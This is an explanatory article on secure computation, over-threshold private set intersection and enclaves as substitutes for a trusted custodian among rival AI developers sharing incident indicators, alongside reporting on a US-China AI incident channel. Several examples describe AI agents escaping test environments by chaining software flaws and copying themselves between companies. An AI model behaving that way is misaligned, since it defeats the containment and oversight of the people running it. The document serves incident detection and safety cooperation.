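# Secure computation and trusted hardware as substitutes for a trusted human custodian

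## What does a trusted custodian do for rivals who share AI incident data?

Secure computation is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a result from their combined data without any of them revealing its own. Trusted hardware aims to do the same with a processor containing a sealed region that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Either can do some of the work of a custodian, which is a person or body that holds confidential information from several parties and decides what each may learn. For example, a national statistics office collects sales figures from competing firms and publishes the industry total without showing any firm another's figures.

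Rival AI developers, and the governments behind them, may need something similar for sharing news of AI incidents. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal by Karson and Koh from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes a gradual decline in a model's performance.

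### Why rivals would warn each other

Karson and Koh's examples all cross borders. In one, an autonomous system malfunctions. In another, thieves who work for no government steal a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and copies spread too widely to be recovered. In a third, someone hijacks an AI system and it attacks power grids or hospitals in several countries at once. An affected country has to guess whether the incident is an accident, a crime or an act of state, and a wrong guess could lead to something worse than the incident. Hearing promptly from the other side makes the guess easier.

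Laboratories have a more ordinary version of the same motive. An attacker who finds a way into one developer's systems will probably try another's, and a prompt that bypasses one model's safeguards may work on other models.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the US side of talks with Beijing, gave similar reasons in October 2026. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports him saying that the two governments had discussed uncontrolled AI agents and the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks. He also claimed that Beijing had seen how powerful the technology was after the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to the American developer Anthropic. This is an American negotiator's account of Chinese thinking, so it deserves some caution. Karson and Koh offer better evidence of Chinese concern. They note that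 Xi Jinping has repeatedly called for systems of risk warning and emergency response, and that China's 2025 national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

Helping a rival avoid accidents has a Cold War precedent. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for permissive action links, which keep nuclear weapons under control and guard against unauthorised launch. The United States thought it would be safer if Soviet weapons were under firm control. It didn't manage to do the same with China or Pakistan, which RAND attributes partly to the lack of earlier contact between experts.

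### What a report gives away

Suppose a developer reports that one of its agents escaped from a test environment by combining two previously unknown software flaws. A rival who reads the report learns that the developer has an agent capable of this, that the flaws exist, and perhaps that the developer hasn't yet fixed them. A report detailed enough for engineers to act on is probably also detailed enough for someone to repeat the escape.

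Material related to an incident can be as sensitive as the incident itself. RAND points out that a test of a model's skill at offensive cyber operations can also be used to train a model in that skill, and that research into the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs. RAND concedes that China's researchers might well find the same things on their own in time, but a lead of a few months could still matter.

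RAND advised avoiding technical cooperation and discussing safer subjects, including incident reporting. The benefit it describes is learning from China's experience of running reporting schemes. Exchanging such lessons reveals very little, so RAND's advice is less reassuring about sharing actual incident reports, which could reveal a great deal. If the sender removes everything sensitive from a report, the remaining warning may be too vague to use.

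### Five developers and a threshold of three

Suppose five AI developers belong to two rival blocs, with A, B and C in one and D and E in the other. Each keeps a private list of incident indicators. An indicator is a short piece of data that would appear in the records of anyone affected by the same problem, such as the address of a server that a runaway agent contacted, the digital fingerprint of a poisoned software package, or the exact wording of a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards. The five want an alert whenever at least three of the lists contain the same indicator.

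One or two sightings may be noise or coincidence, but sightings by three of the five developers suggest a problem is spreading. Nine of the ten possible groups of three include members of both blocs. D and E can never reach the threshold by themselves, and A, B and C can do so only if all three have seen the same thing, so the scheme is worth little unless rivals take part.

Everything below the threshold should stay hidden. If only B and D hold an indicator, A, C and E should learn nothing about it, and B and D shouldn't learn that they have it in common.

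### The custodian's seven tasks

Each developer sends its list to a custodian whom all five trust. The custodian compares the lists and tells the developers about whatever crosses the threshold. This involves seven separate jobs.

1. Keeping secrets. The custodian has to protect the lists from outside thieves, from the other developers and from its own staff, for as long as the contents could do harm. For an unpatched weakness that might be a few weeks. For a method of making a pathogen it is more or less for ever.
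2. Matching reports. It finds the entries that several lists share. A competent analyst will also notice when two developers have written down the same server in different ways, which a literal comparison would miss.
3. Computing totals. It counts how many lists contain each indicator. The five may want other figures too, for instance how many escapes from test environments they have had between them this quarter.
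4. Checking that reports are credible. An entry can be a mistake, or a trick. Say D suspects that A and B have both suffered a particular attack. D can put the indicator on its own list without ever having seen it, and if the alert then goes off, D has its answer. A custodian can ask D for the logs.
5. Judging urgency. The same server address on three lists could belong to a harmless program that scans the whole internet, or it could be the first trace of an agent copying itself from one company to the next. The count is three in both cases.
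6. Deciding whom to tell, and how much. The candidates include the three developers that hold the indicator, all five, their governments, and a hospital that doesn't know it is the target. In an emergency the custodian may have to break its own promise of secrecy.
7. Answering for mistakes. If a false alarm shuts down a service, or a real alarm never comes, somebody has to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences.

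Any substitute for a custodian has to do the same jobs. Secrecy, matching and counting follow rules that the five could write down in advance. Credibility, urgency and disclosure depend on facts that none of their lists contain. Accountability requires a person or institution that others can hold responsible.

The arrangement also has a weakness, because the custodian sees everything. Anyone who bribes it, hacks it or serves it with a court order gets five developers' secrets at once. Law and reputation keep that risk tolerable between companies in one country, but between rival states it is hard to say where the custodian would be based or whose courts it would obey.

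### The US-China channel

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but very few details are public. Bessent proposed it to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Each country would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) that Bessent presented the channel as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks.

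Five days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident.

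Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) lists the channel among the things the two sides still expect to set up. It would be a direct line for either country to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. The Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) says the two sides have already agreed to establish it. Both versions make sense if the governments have agreed on the principle but not on how the channel would work. Bessent did not give a start date or explain how anyone would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

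Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's official summary promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a breakthrough. The next day Trump told journalists that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gave no details of what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent then said that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. None of these accounts includes a procedure or an opening date for the incident channel.

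The two governments have described a direct line between them, with no custodian. Each government decides for itself what is urgent, what is credible and what to pass on. A joint body above them looks unlikely for now. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, responded to the September deal by writing that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

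Direct lines between Beijing and Washington also have a poor record. Karson and Koh recall that calls on the hotline went unanswered after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two aircraft near Hainan in 2001. The separate telephone link between the defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Neither line has staff who could interpret an AI incident. Karson and Koh would therefore put the new channel in civilian agencies with technical staff, limit it to factual information about incidents, and keep the staff in practice with routine exchanges between emergencies.

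All of this assumes that the governments have something to report. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 Project Syndicate column, Lee and Hedlin argue that they mostly don't, because the leading AI companies in both countries do not yet supply the information such a channel would need. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. The main federal office for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

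In China, by contrast, the government has ample authority over its companies, Lee and Hedlin write, but it has divided supervision of AI among several ministries and agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of the most experienced specialists work in private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models, let alone its internal records.

Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped on both sides but would start on the channel anyway, since negotiating it will take time. That is reasonable for a telephone line, which can be set up before there is anything to report. Starting early helps less with joint computation, because cryptography can't produce a useful alert if the five developers' lists are empty or leave out the incidents that matter.

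### The basic tools

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) lets parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs while learning only its output. For the five developers, the inputs are their lists of indicators, and the function returns the indicators that appear on at least three lists.

Private set intersection (PSI) is a more specialised protocol that reveals the items several private lists share and hides the rest. Plain PSI among all five developers would reveal only the items that appear on every list. They need over-threshold PSI, a variant that reveals an item only if at least *t* lists contain it; here *t* is 3.

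Many such protocols use secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that only a large enough group of holders can rebuild it. To split the number 7 among three people, one can hand out 52, 81 and 74, which add up to 207, and agree that only the last two digits of the sum count. Any two of the people together still know nothing about the secret, because the missing piece could be any number from 0 to 99. This version needs all three pieces, but others let any three holders out of five rebuild the secret.

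A zero-knowledge proof establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could use one to convince the others that its list has no more than 500 entries without showing them any entries. It could not use one to prove that the listed incidents took place.

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed region of a processor designed to hide code and data from whoever runs the machine, though researchers have broken into several. The five could encrypt their lists and send them to a program inside an enclave. They would first want remote attestation, a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running in the enclave, so that they don't send their lists to a program that copies them out.

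Cryptographers also have to say what kind of cheating a protocol can withstand. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more from what it sees. For example, D might run the agreed software but save every message it receives and study them afterwards. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. D could send garbled messages to see how the others react, or quit once it has the result but before the others get it. Protection against malicious parties usually requires more computing and communication, but developers in rival blocs would have trouble justifying weaker protection.

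## What does it mean for a protocol to be as good as a trusted party?

Cryptographers compare a protocol with an ideal trusted party, a custodian that could never exist because nobody can bribe, hack or subpoena it and it never makes a mistake. It would compare the five developers' lists, announce whatever crosses the threshold and forget the rest. A protocol is secure if a cheat can do no more damage by attacking it than by dealing with the ideal party.

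Comparing a protocol to an ideal trusted party is safer than checking it against a list of requirements, such as secrecy and correct answers, because it's easy to leave a requirement off the list. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) gives the example of a sealed-bid auction in which a cheat bids exactly one dollar more than an honest rival. Under some encryption schemes, the cheat can do this without reading the rival's bid, by altering the encrypted bid so that it decrypts to a slightly higher number. This ruins the auction even though every bid stays secret. An ideal trusted party prevents it by collecting all the bids before it tells anyone anything.

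### The simulator

Suppose D records everything it sees while the protocol runs: its own list, the random numbers its machine generated and every message that arrived. Cryptographers call this record D's view. Now suppose a program, called a simulator, can produce fake views using only D's list and the final answer, and nobody can tell them from real ones. Then the real messages can't have taught D anything beyond the answer, because D could have made them up itself.

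Lindell gives the formula for two parties with private inputs $x$ and $y$, who run a protocol $\pi$ to compute a function $f$. If both follow the protocol, and $f$ involves no randomness, the first party learns nothing extra when there is an efficient program $S_1$ such that

$$\{S_1(1^n, x, f_1(x,y))\}_{x,y,n} \overset{c}{\equiv} \{\mathrm{view}^{\pi}_1(x,y,n)\}_{x,y,n}$$

Here $f_1(x,y)$ is the first party's answer and $n$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the keys ($1^n$ is a conventional way to pass $n$ to the program). The sign in the middle means that no program with a feasible running time can tell the two sides apart, except with an advantage that becomes negligible as $n$ grows. A secure protocol must also have a matching simulator for the second party and produce the right answer.

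The test above is not enough for functions that involve chance. Lindell imagines a function that gives each party its own random sample of the pooled data. A protocol that gives both parties the same sample would pass the test, because each sample looks random by itself, yet each party would know exactly what the other received. The full definition therefore compares each party's view together with everybody's outputs.

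A malicious party may ignore its real input $x$ and use something else, so a simulator that starts from $x$ is no longer enough. The definition instead compares two whole worlds. In the ideal world, the honest party gives its true input to the trusted party and the cheat gives whatever it likes. In the real world, they run $\pi$. For every efficient attacker $A$ in the real world there has to be an efficient attacker $S$ in the ideal world such that

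$$\{\mathrm{IDEAL}_{f,S(z),i}(x,y,n)\}_{x,y,z,n} \overset{c}{\equiv} \{\mathrm{REAL}_{\pi,A(z),i}(x,y,n)\}_{x,y,z,n}$$

where $i$ is the party that cheats and $z$ is anything the attacker knew beforehand. Each side of the formula contains the attacker's output and the honest party's output, so it covers wrong answers as well as leaks.

A protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties can fail completely when one of them cheats. One of Lindell's examples is oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two bits and a receiver learns one of them without the sender finding out which. The protocol he analyses is provably secure if the receiver follows the rules, but a receiver that generates one of its numbers slightly differently learns both bits, and the sender cannot detect this.

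These ideas took about twenty years to work out. Yao posed the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know who is richer without disclosing their fortunes. In 1987 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed that a group could compute any function securely, even with malicious members, as long as most members were honest. *Security and Composition of Multiparty Cryptographic Protocols* (Canetti, 2000) then gave general definitions of security and proved that protocols meeting those definitions stay secure when combined into larger ones.

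That still left the problem of protocols that run at the same time. The five developers might compare lists every hour while some of them ran a similar scheme with other partners, and a cheat could copy messages from one run into another. Canetti (2000), in *Universally Composable Security*, proposed a stricter definition under which a protocol remains secure whatever else is running. Meeting it usually takes more computation, and the parties may have to agree on something in advance, such as a random string that none of them chose.

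### Adding up three secrets

A small example shows how the simulator works. Suppose A, B and D want to know the total number of times AI agents have escaped from their test environments this quarter, but none wants to reveal its own count. A has had 4 escapes, B 7 and D 2. They do all their arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101. This gives the right total as long as the total is below 101.

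Each developer uses secret sharing to split its count into three random pieces that add up to it, then keeps one piece and sends out the other two.

| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for D | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's pieces | 30 | 50 | 25 | 105 | 4 |
| B's pieces | 60 | 11 | 37 | 108 | 7 |
| D's pieces | 90 | 5 | 8 | 103 | 2 |
| Column sum, modulo 101 | 79 | 66 | 70 | 215 | 13 |

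Each developer adds up the pieces in its column and announces the result. The three results add up to 215, which leaves a remainder of 13, the true total.

A has received 60 from B and 90 from D, and has heard the announcements 66 and 70. A simulator for A is given only A's own pieces and the total of 13. It picks two incoming pieces and B's announcement at random, say 20, 15 and 40. A's column then comes to 65, so D's announcement has to be 9, because 65, 40 and 9 add up to 114, which is 13 modulo 101. The fake messages (20, 15, 40, 9) are exactly as likely as the real ones (60, 90, 66, 70), so A couldn't tell which set was real even with unlimited computing power, a stronger guarantee than the formula requires.

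The protocol isn't secure against malicious parties. If D speaks last, it can hear 79 and 66, work out that the total is 13, and announce 57 instead of 70. The others then get 202, which leaves a total of zero. D could also have lied to the ideal trusted party, but only before it knew the total, so it couldn't have chosen the result.

With only two parties, the total reveals each party's count to the other. If A and B add their counts and get 11, A subtracts its own 4 and learns that B had 7. The simulator still works perfectly, because it receives the total too, so the protocol is as good as the ideal trusted party even though A learns B's count. The same thing happens with three parties if A and B share their counts, since they can subtract 4 and 7 from the total of 13 and learn that C had 2. If all five developers took part, A, B and C could together work out the combined count of D and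 E, and vice versa.

### Honest majorities and early leavers

A protocol's guarantees depend on how many parties might be cheating together. Dodis and Rabin set out the main results in *Cryptography and Game Theory*. Suppose every pair of parties has a private channel, and all parties share a broadcast channel that ensures everyone receives the same message. If fewer than half of the parties cheat, the honest ones always get the correct answer. If half or more cheat, a protocol can still keep inputs private and prevent wrong answers, but the cheats may learn the answer and stop everyone else from getting it. These guarantees assume that the cheats have limited computing power. Beaver showed in *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* that, with broadcast, the honest-majority result doesn't need unproven cryptographic assumptions. Without broadcast, a protocol can protect against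 cheats with unlimited computing power only if they make up less than a third of the parties.

So the five developers can tolerate two cheaters, but A, B and C are three. Protocols for an honest majority typically use Shamir's secret sharing, which would let any three of the five rebuild a secret, so A, B and C could pool their pieces and read D's and E's lists. D and E would be wise to insist on a protocol that protects even one honest party against the other four, and to accept that the others might quit partway through. Beaver's thesis, *Security, Fault-Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, posted online in 2021, describes protocols in which a dishonest majority can do nothing but quit, because it cannot make honest parties accept wrong values.

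A party can gain a lot by quitting as soon as it learns the result. A, B and C could learn that a poisoned software package had reached three developers and then drop the connection, giving them a head start on removing it from their own systems or exploiting it in someone else's.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no protocol can, in general, prevent a party from gaining an advantage by quitting early. He considered two parties who exchange messages for $r$ rounds to agree on a random bit. Each must still output a bit if the other goes silent, so each has a fallback bit ready at every round. Before the first message, the two fallbacks are independent and agree only by chance. By the end, they should agree nearly always. Agreement has to improve one message at a time, so at some point one party can predict the result better than the other. If that party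 dislikes the likely result, it can quit and leave the other with an out-of-date fallback.

For a protocol with $r$ rounds, Cleve listed $4r+1$ simple quitting strategies and calculated how much each would bias the honest party's bit. If honest parties agree with probability at least $\tfrac{1}{2}+\varepsilon$, the average bias is at least $\varepsilon/(4r+1)$, so at least one strategy achieves that much. If honest parties always agree, $\varepsilon$ is one half, and the guaranteed bias is about 1.2 percentage points for ten rounds and an eighth of a point for a hundred. This lower bound shrinks as rounds are added but stays above zero for any finite number of rounds.

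Cleve extended the proof to larger groups by dividing them into two halves and treating each half as a single party, which is why two rival blocs are the bad case. Adding a sixth developer to D and E's bloc wouldn't help, because each bloc would then be half of the group and neither would have an honest majority to rely on. Adding two neutral participants to the original five would work better, because A, B and C would then be three out of seven and would have to win over at least one neutral to regain a majority. But the developers were already short of neutral participants whom both blocs trust, although each neutral here would hold only pieces of the data.

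### Functions that escape

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that two parties can compute some interesting functions fairly without an honest majority. For two decades, most cryptographers had assumed that Cleve's result ruled this out. Cleve's result does rule out fair computation of XOR, which reveals whether two private bits differ, but two parties can fairly compute AND, OR and the answer to Yao's millionaires' problem, provided the range of possible fortunes isn't too large.

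One protocol for the millionaires' problem has a round for each possible number, and a party whose number is 3 gets the answer in round 3. Suppose the first party has 3, the second has 7, and they want to know whether the first number is larger. The first party learns in round 3 that it isn't, then quits in round 5 to keep the answer from the second party. The second party doesn't have its answer yet, so it assumes that the first party's number was 5, the round in which it quit. Since 5 isn't larger than 7, the second party still reaches the right answer. If the second party's number had been 2, it would already have received its answer in round 2. In either case, the second party gets the right answer, so the first party gains nothing by quitting.

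Asharov (2014), in *Towards Characterizing Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, found that more than 99.999 per cent of yes-or-no functions have a fair protocol when one party has 31 possible inputs and the other has 30. Asharov's examples include checking whether two private sets share any elements.

*Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact test for which yes-or-no functions have a fair protocol when both parties get the same answer. The test uses a table of the function's values, written as zeros and ones, with one party's inputs down the side and the other's along the top. A fair protocol exists if and only if some combination of the rows, or of the columns, with weights that add up to 1, gives all ones or all zeros. The table for AND has a row of zeros, so AND passes.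 XOR fails because its rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and any permitted combination of them has entries that add up to 1, so it can't be (0, 0) or (1, 1). The same is true of its columns.

The developers' alert does surprisingly well on this test. For a single indicator, with each bloc treated as one party, the first bloc has zero to three sightings, the second has zero to two, and they want to know whether the total is at least three. If the first bloc has no sightings, the answer is always no, so the table contains a row of zeros. The question is a small version of the millionaires' problem, because the total is at least three exactly when the first bloc's count is at least three minus the second's.

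Two blocs could therefore run a fair alert for a short agreed list of incidents, one item at a time. If anyone quit after item twenty, both sides would have the same twenty answers. However, the members of each bloc would have to pool their sightings, or run a further protocol among themselves to hide them. An agreed list is also much less useful than free-form lists of server addresses and file fingerprints, because nobody can go through every possible address one by one.

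Where complete fairness is impossible, protocols can sometimes offer partial fairness. In a gradual release, the parties reveal the answer bit by bit, so that if one quits, both need a similar amount of computing to finish. That would work better for two parties with similar computing power than for two blocs with very different numbers of chips. Gordon and Katz (2010), in *Partial fairness in secure two-party computation*, defined partial fairness using the same real/ideal comparison as the rest of the field and showed that it is possible for a broad range of functions. Dodis and Rabin also note that complete fairness becomes possible with any number of cheating parties if the parties have envelopes that stay shut until a set time and then open for everybody.

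### What the ideal trusted party would get wrong

Even a perfect implementation shares the faults of the ideal trusted party, which accepts whatever inputs it is given. Dodis and Rabin point out that a faulty party can replace its input with another, and the definition counts the replacement as that party's real input. D's trick of listing an indicator it has never seen would therefore work on the ideal trusted party too. Digital signatures can help when an outside authority has vouched for the data, but nobody signs a developer's account of its own accidents. Proving later that D lied requires evidence from outside the computation.

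The trusted party also computes whatever function the parties chose, even if they chose badly. If the threshold is three and a dangerous agent has broken into only two developers' systems, the protocol is working correctly when it raises no alert.

The output can be revealing too, as it was when two parties added up their counts. Repeated runs make this worse. Suppose A, B, C and D publish a total of 15 on Monday, and E joins them on Tuesday for a new total of 18. If nothing else has changed, E had three incidents. Each run was secure by the strictest definition, and universal composability doesn't prevent this leak, because the ideal trusted party would have announced the same two totals. The developers have to decide beforehand which answers are safe to publish, and how often.

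### Would they tell the truth?

Cryptographers usually divide parties into honest and dishonest ones without asking what they want, which is where game theorists start. Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, asked when self-interested people would tell the truth to a perfectly reliable centre that announces the result to everyone. Each participant mainly wants to know the right answer, but would also like the others to get it wrong. Their example is a group of biologists who have each deciphered part of a genome. Each needs the whole sequence, but would rather be the only one to publish it.

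Parity is the worst case. Suppose the developers ask whether an odd or an even number of them have seen a certain indicator. D has seen it but says it hasn't, so the centre announces the wrong answer to all five. D knows that its lie reversed the answer, so it alone can work out the correct one. A secure protocol doesn't prevent this, because D only lied about its input.

With a majority vote, D's lie changes the result only if the other four are split two against two. D can't always tell whether they were split, so by lying it risks getting the wrong answer itself.

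Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that people with these preferences will report their inputs to a yes-or-no function truthfully exactly when the function is neither reversible nor dominated. A function is reversible if some participant can always flip the result by changing their own input, whatever the others enter. It is dominated if one of some participant's two possible inputs settles the result by itself, while the other could lead to a different result.

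An alert at three out of five is a majority vote on each indicator, so it passes. Thresholds of one and five both fail. If one sighting is enough, a developer that has seen the indicator already knows the answer is yes, and by not reporting it may convince the others that nobody has seen it. If all five are necessary, a developer that hasn't seen the indicator already knows the answer is no and can safely claim that it has. Totals are open to the same trick as parity, although they aren't yes-or-no functions. If D reports 12 escapes instead of 2, everyone else hears that the total is 23, while D subtracts ten to get the true total of 13.

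This is encouraging for the threshold alert, though the model's assumptions about what people want are quite strong. It assumes that no participant will accept a tiny risk of getting the wrong answer in order to mislead the others. A developer in a rival bloc might well accept a risk of one in a thousand, and might also care more about hiding its own failures than about any answer. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extended the model to include the wishes to hide one's own input and to see other people's. With the original two, that makes four wishes, which can be ranked in 24 ways. For yes-or-no functions, these rankings reduce to four distinct cases.

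Shoham and Tennenholtz found that when people's inputs are independent, small payments from the centre can make them honest about dominated functions but not about reversible ones. When inputs are correlated, payments can work for any function, because the centre can base each payment on how a report fits with the others. Incident reports probably are correlated, since attackers try the same thing on several targets. It is less clear who would pay laboratories on both sides of a geopolitical rivalry.

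Another option is to reward participants only with what they learn from the computation. *Sharing Information with Competitors* (Branzei et al., 2018) studies how to get rivals to join on those terms. The participant with the best data is the hardest to persuade, because it has the most to give away and perhaps the least to gain.

Selfish parties also have a reason to hold back their last message. In the adding example, once D has heard 79 and 66, it gains nothing by announcing 70. Halpern and Teague considered parties who want the answer and prefer that as few others as possible learn it. They showed that no procedure with a fixed running time works for such parties, because everyone knows in advance which step is last. Procedures of random length work because if D can't tell whether the current round is real or a dummy, it may miss the answer by leaving early.

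Some later work seemed more discouraging, describing a two-party problem in which no fair protocol for self-interested parties gave the correct result more than half the time. In *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, Groce and Katz (2012) noticed that the parties in that example had no incentive to run the protocol, so we can infer little from it about parties who want the answer.

### Replacing a mediator with conversation

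Economists have similarly asked whether the players in a game could do without a mediator and get the same result by talking among themselves. A mediator is an outsider who may listen to the players, make a random choice and give each of them private advice. A traffic light does a simple version of this job at a crossroads. It signals one driver to go and the other to stop, and each does best to obey as long as the other does.

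Forges in 1990 and Bárány in 1992 showed that, broadly, four or more players can replace a trusted mediator by talking among themselves, if every pair can talk privately. Two players generally can't do this just by talking. In 2000 Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed that two players could do it with cryptography, if neither had enough computing power to break it. If one player quits early, the other responds with whatever move hurts the quitter most.

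Five developers is one more than these results require, but the results protect against a player who breaks the rules alone, and A, B and C might break them together. If each bloc counts as a single player, there are only two players, and they would need both the cryptography and a punishment. The quitter has to lose more from the punishment than it gains by leaving with the answer. Exclusion from future alerts might be enough for a minor incident, but probably not for one that gives a bloc a decisive head start.

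## How can parties raise a joint alert without pooling their data?

The simplest idea is for the five developers to swap hashes of their indicators. A hash function turns any data into a short string of characters. The same data always gives the same string, and the function can't be run in reverse to recover the data. If A and B both list the same server address, their hashes match and they know they share it.

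This fails for server addresses because there are too few of them. IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, uses 32-bit addresses, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion. Excluding reserved addresses leaves about 3.7 billion (Guan, van Assen and Erkin, 2024, *Collective Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection Protocols for Cyber Threat Intelligence*). D can hash them all and look for the results in A's list, which takes about six minutes at ten million hashes a second. The developers could mix a secret password into every hash to keep outsiders from doing this, but D would have to know the password too.

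Long, unpredictable data, such as the exact wording of a prompt, is much harder to guess, but swapping hashes would still reveal overlaps below the threshold.

### Hashing with someone else's key

A better method is to make the hash depend on a key that the participant doing the hashing doesn't have. An oblivious pseudorandom function is a protocol in which the participant gets a keyed hash of an item from a key holder. The participant learns nothing about the key, and the key holder learns neither the item nor the hash.

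*Over-Threshold Multiparty Private Set Intersection for Collaborative Network Intrusion Detection* (Arpaci, Boutaba and Kerschbaum, 2025) uses a version based on raising numbers to secret powers. The participant hashes its item $x$ to a number $H(x)$, picks a random $r$ and sends $H(x)^r$ to the key holder. The key holder raises this to its secret power $K$ and returns the result. The participant then cancels $r$ to get $H(x)^K$ and hashes that value.

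Here is a small example, using arithmetic modulo 23. A's item hashes to 3 and A picks $r = 4$, so it sends $3^4 = 81$, which is 12 modulo 23. The key holder has $K = 5$ and returns $12^5$, which is 18. A cancels its 4 by raising 18 to the power of 3 and gets 13, the same as $3^5$. The 3 cancels the 4 because $3 \times 4 = 12$ and powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps. If B has the same item and picks $r = 7$, it sends 2, gets back 9 and also ends up with 13. The key holder sees only 12 and 2, and with numbers of a realistic size it couldn't tell that they came from the same item.

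Two developers, A and B, can now do private set intersection. B holds the key and sends A the keyed hashes of its own list. A gets the keyed hashes of its own items through the protocol and looks for matches. A can no longer try all 4.3 billion addresses by itself, because it needs B's help with each one, and B can stop answering after 500.

If every pair of developers did this, they would learn about overlaps between only two developers, which should stay hidden. They could instead compute the intersection for every group of three. That is feasible for five developers, who form ten such groups, but 33 participants would form 5,456.

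### Shares of zero

Over-threshold PSI can avoid all those separate intersections by using Shamir's secret sharing. In Shamir's scheme, a dealer draws a curve that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number, and gives each holder one point on the curve. For a threshold of two the curve is a straight line. Two points fix the line, but a single point is compatible with any secret at all. For a threshold of $t$ the dealer uses

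$$f(x) = S + c_1x + c_2x^2 + \dots + c_{t-1}x^{t-1}$$

where $S$ is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and all arithmetic is modulo a prime number.

*Practical Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection* (Mahdavi, Humphries and colleagues, 2020) describes an unusual use of secret sharing. The secret is always zero, which every party knows, and the item determines the curve. When enough parties hold the same item, their points lie on the same curve and reconstruct zero. Points from different items almost always give some other number.

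Arpaci and colleagues use the same idea. For a threshold of two, each item has a slope, which comes from a keyed function, and party number $i$ multiplies the slope by $i$ to get its share. Suppose the numbers are modulo 97, and the slope for a certain server address is 13. A is party 1 and gets 13. B is party 2 and gets 26. The rule for reconstructing the secret from these two parties is to double A's share and subtract B's:

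$$2 \times 13 - 26 = 0$$

So A and B hold the same address. If B had listed a different address with a slope of 40, its share would be 80, and $2 \times 13 - 80$ is $-54$, or 43 modulo 97. B also has to write the address exactly as A does, because any difference changes the slope.

The developers' threshold of three requires a parabola. If an item's coefficients are 13 and 5, A, B and C get 18, 46 and 84. Their rule takes three times A's share, subtracts three times B's and adds C's, which gives $54 - 138 + 84 = 0$. Any two of these shares reveal nothing without the third.

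With arithmetic modulo 97, different items would give zero by chance about once in 97 tries. Arpaci and colleagues use the prime $2^{61}-1$, which makes this extremely rare.

### Finding the shares that belong together

The parties send their shares to an aggregator, which looks for combinations that give zero. The shares look random, so they don't reveal which ones to combine. With five lists of 500 items and a threshold of three, there are 1.25 billion possible combinations. With 33 lists of 144,045 items, there are more than $10^{19}$.

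The parties could label each share with a keyed hash of its item, but then the aggregator would see every overlap, including those below the threshold. Mahdavi and colleagues instead had the parties sort their shares into bins and pad the bins with dummies to equal size. The aggregator then had to try combinations only within each bin, but this still took too long at higher thresholds. When Yang, You and colleagues (2025) ran the method in *Practical Traceable Over-Threshold Multi-Party Private Set Intersection*, it took more than nine hours with ten participants, 32 items each and a threshold of seven.

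Arpaci and colleagues allow only one share per bin:

1. Each party makes 20 tables. Each table has $t \times M$ bins, where $M$ is the length of the longest list. A keyed hash assigns every item to a bin in every table. When two items land in the same bin, another keyed hash decides which of them stays.
2. The party puts its shares in the bins, fills the empty bins with random numbers and sends the tables to the aggregator.
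3. For every group of $t$ parties, the aggregator goes through the tables and checks whether the $t$ numbers in the same position give zero.
4. The aggregator tells each party where its matches are. The party looks up which items it put there.

The aggregator now has to try combinations of parties but not combinations of items. For 33 lists of 144,045 items, that means about 47 billion checks.

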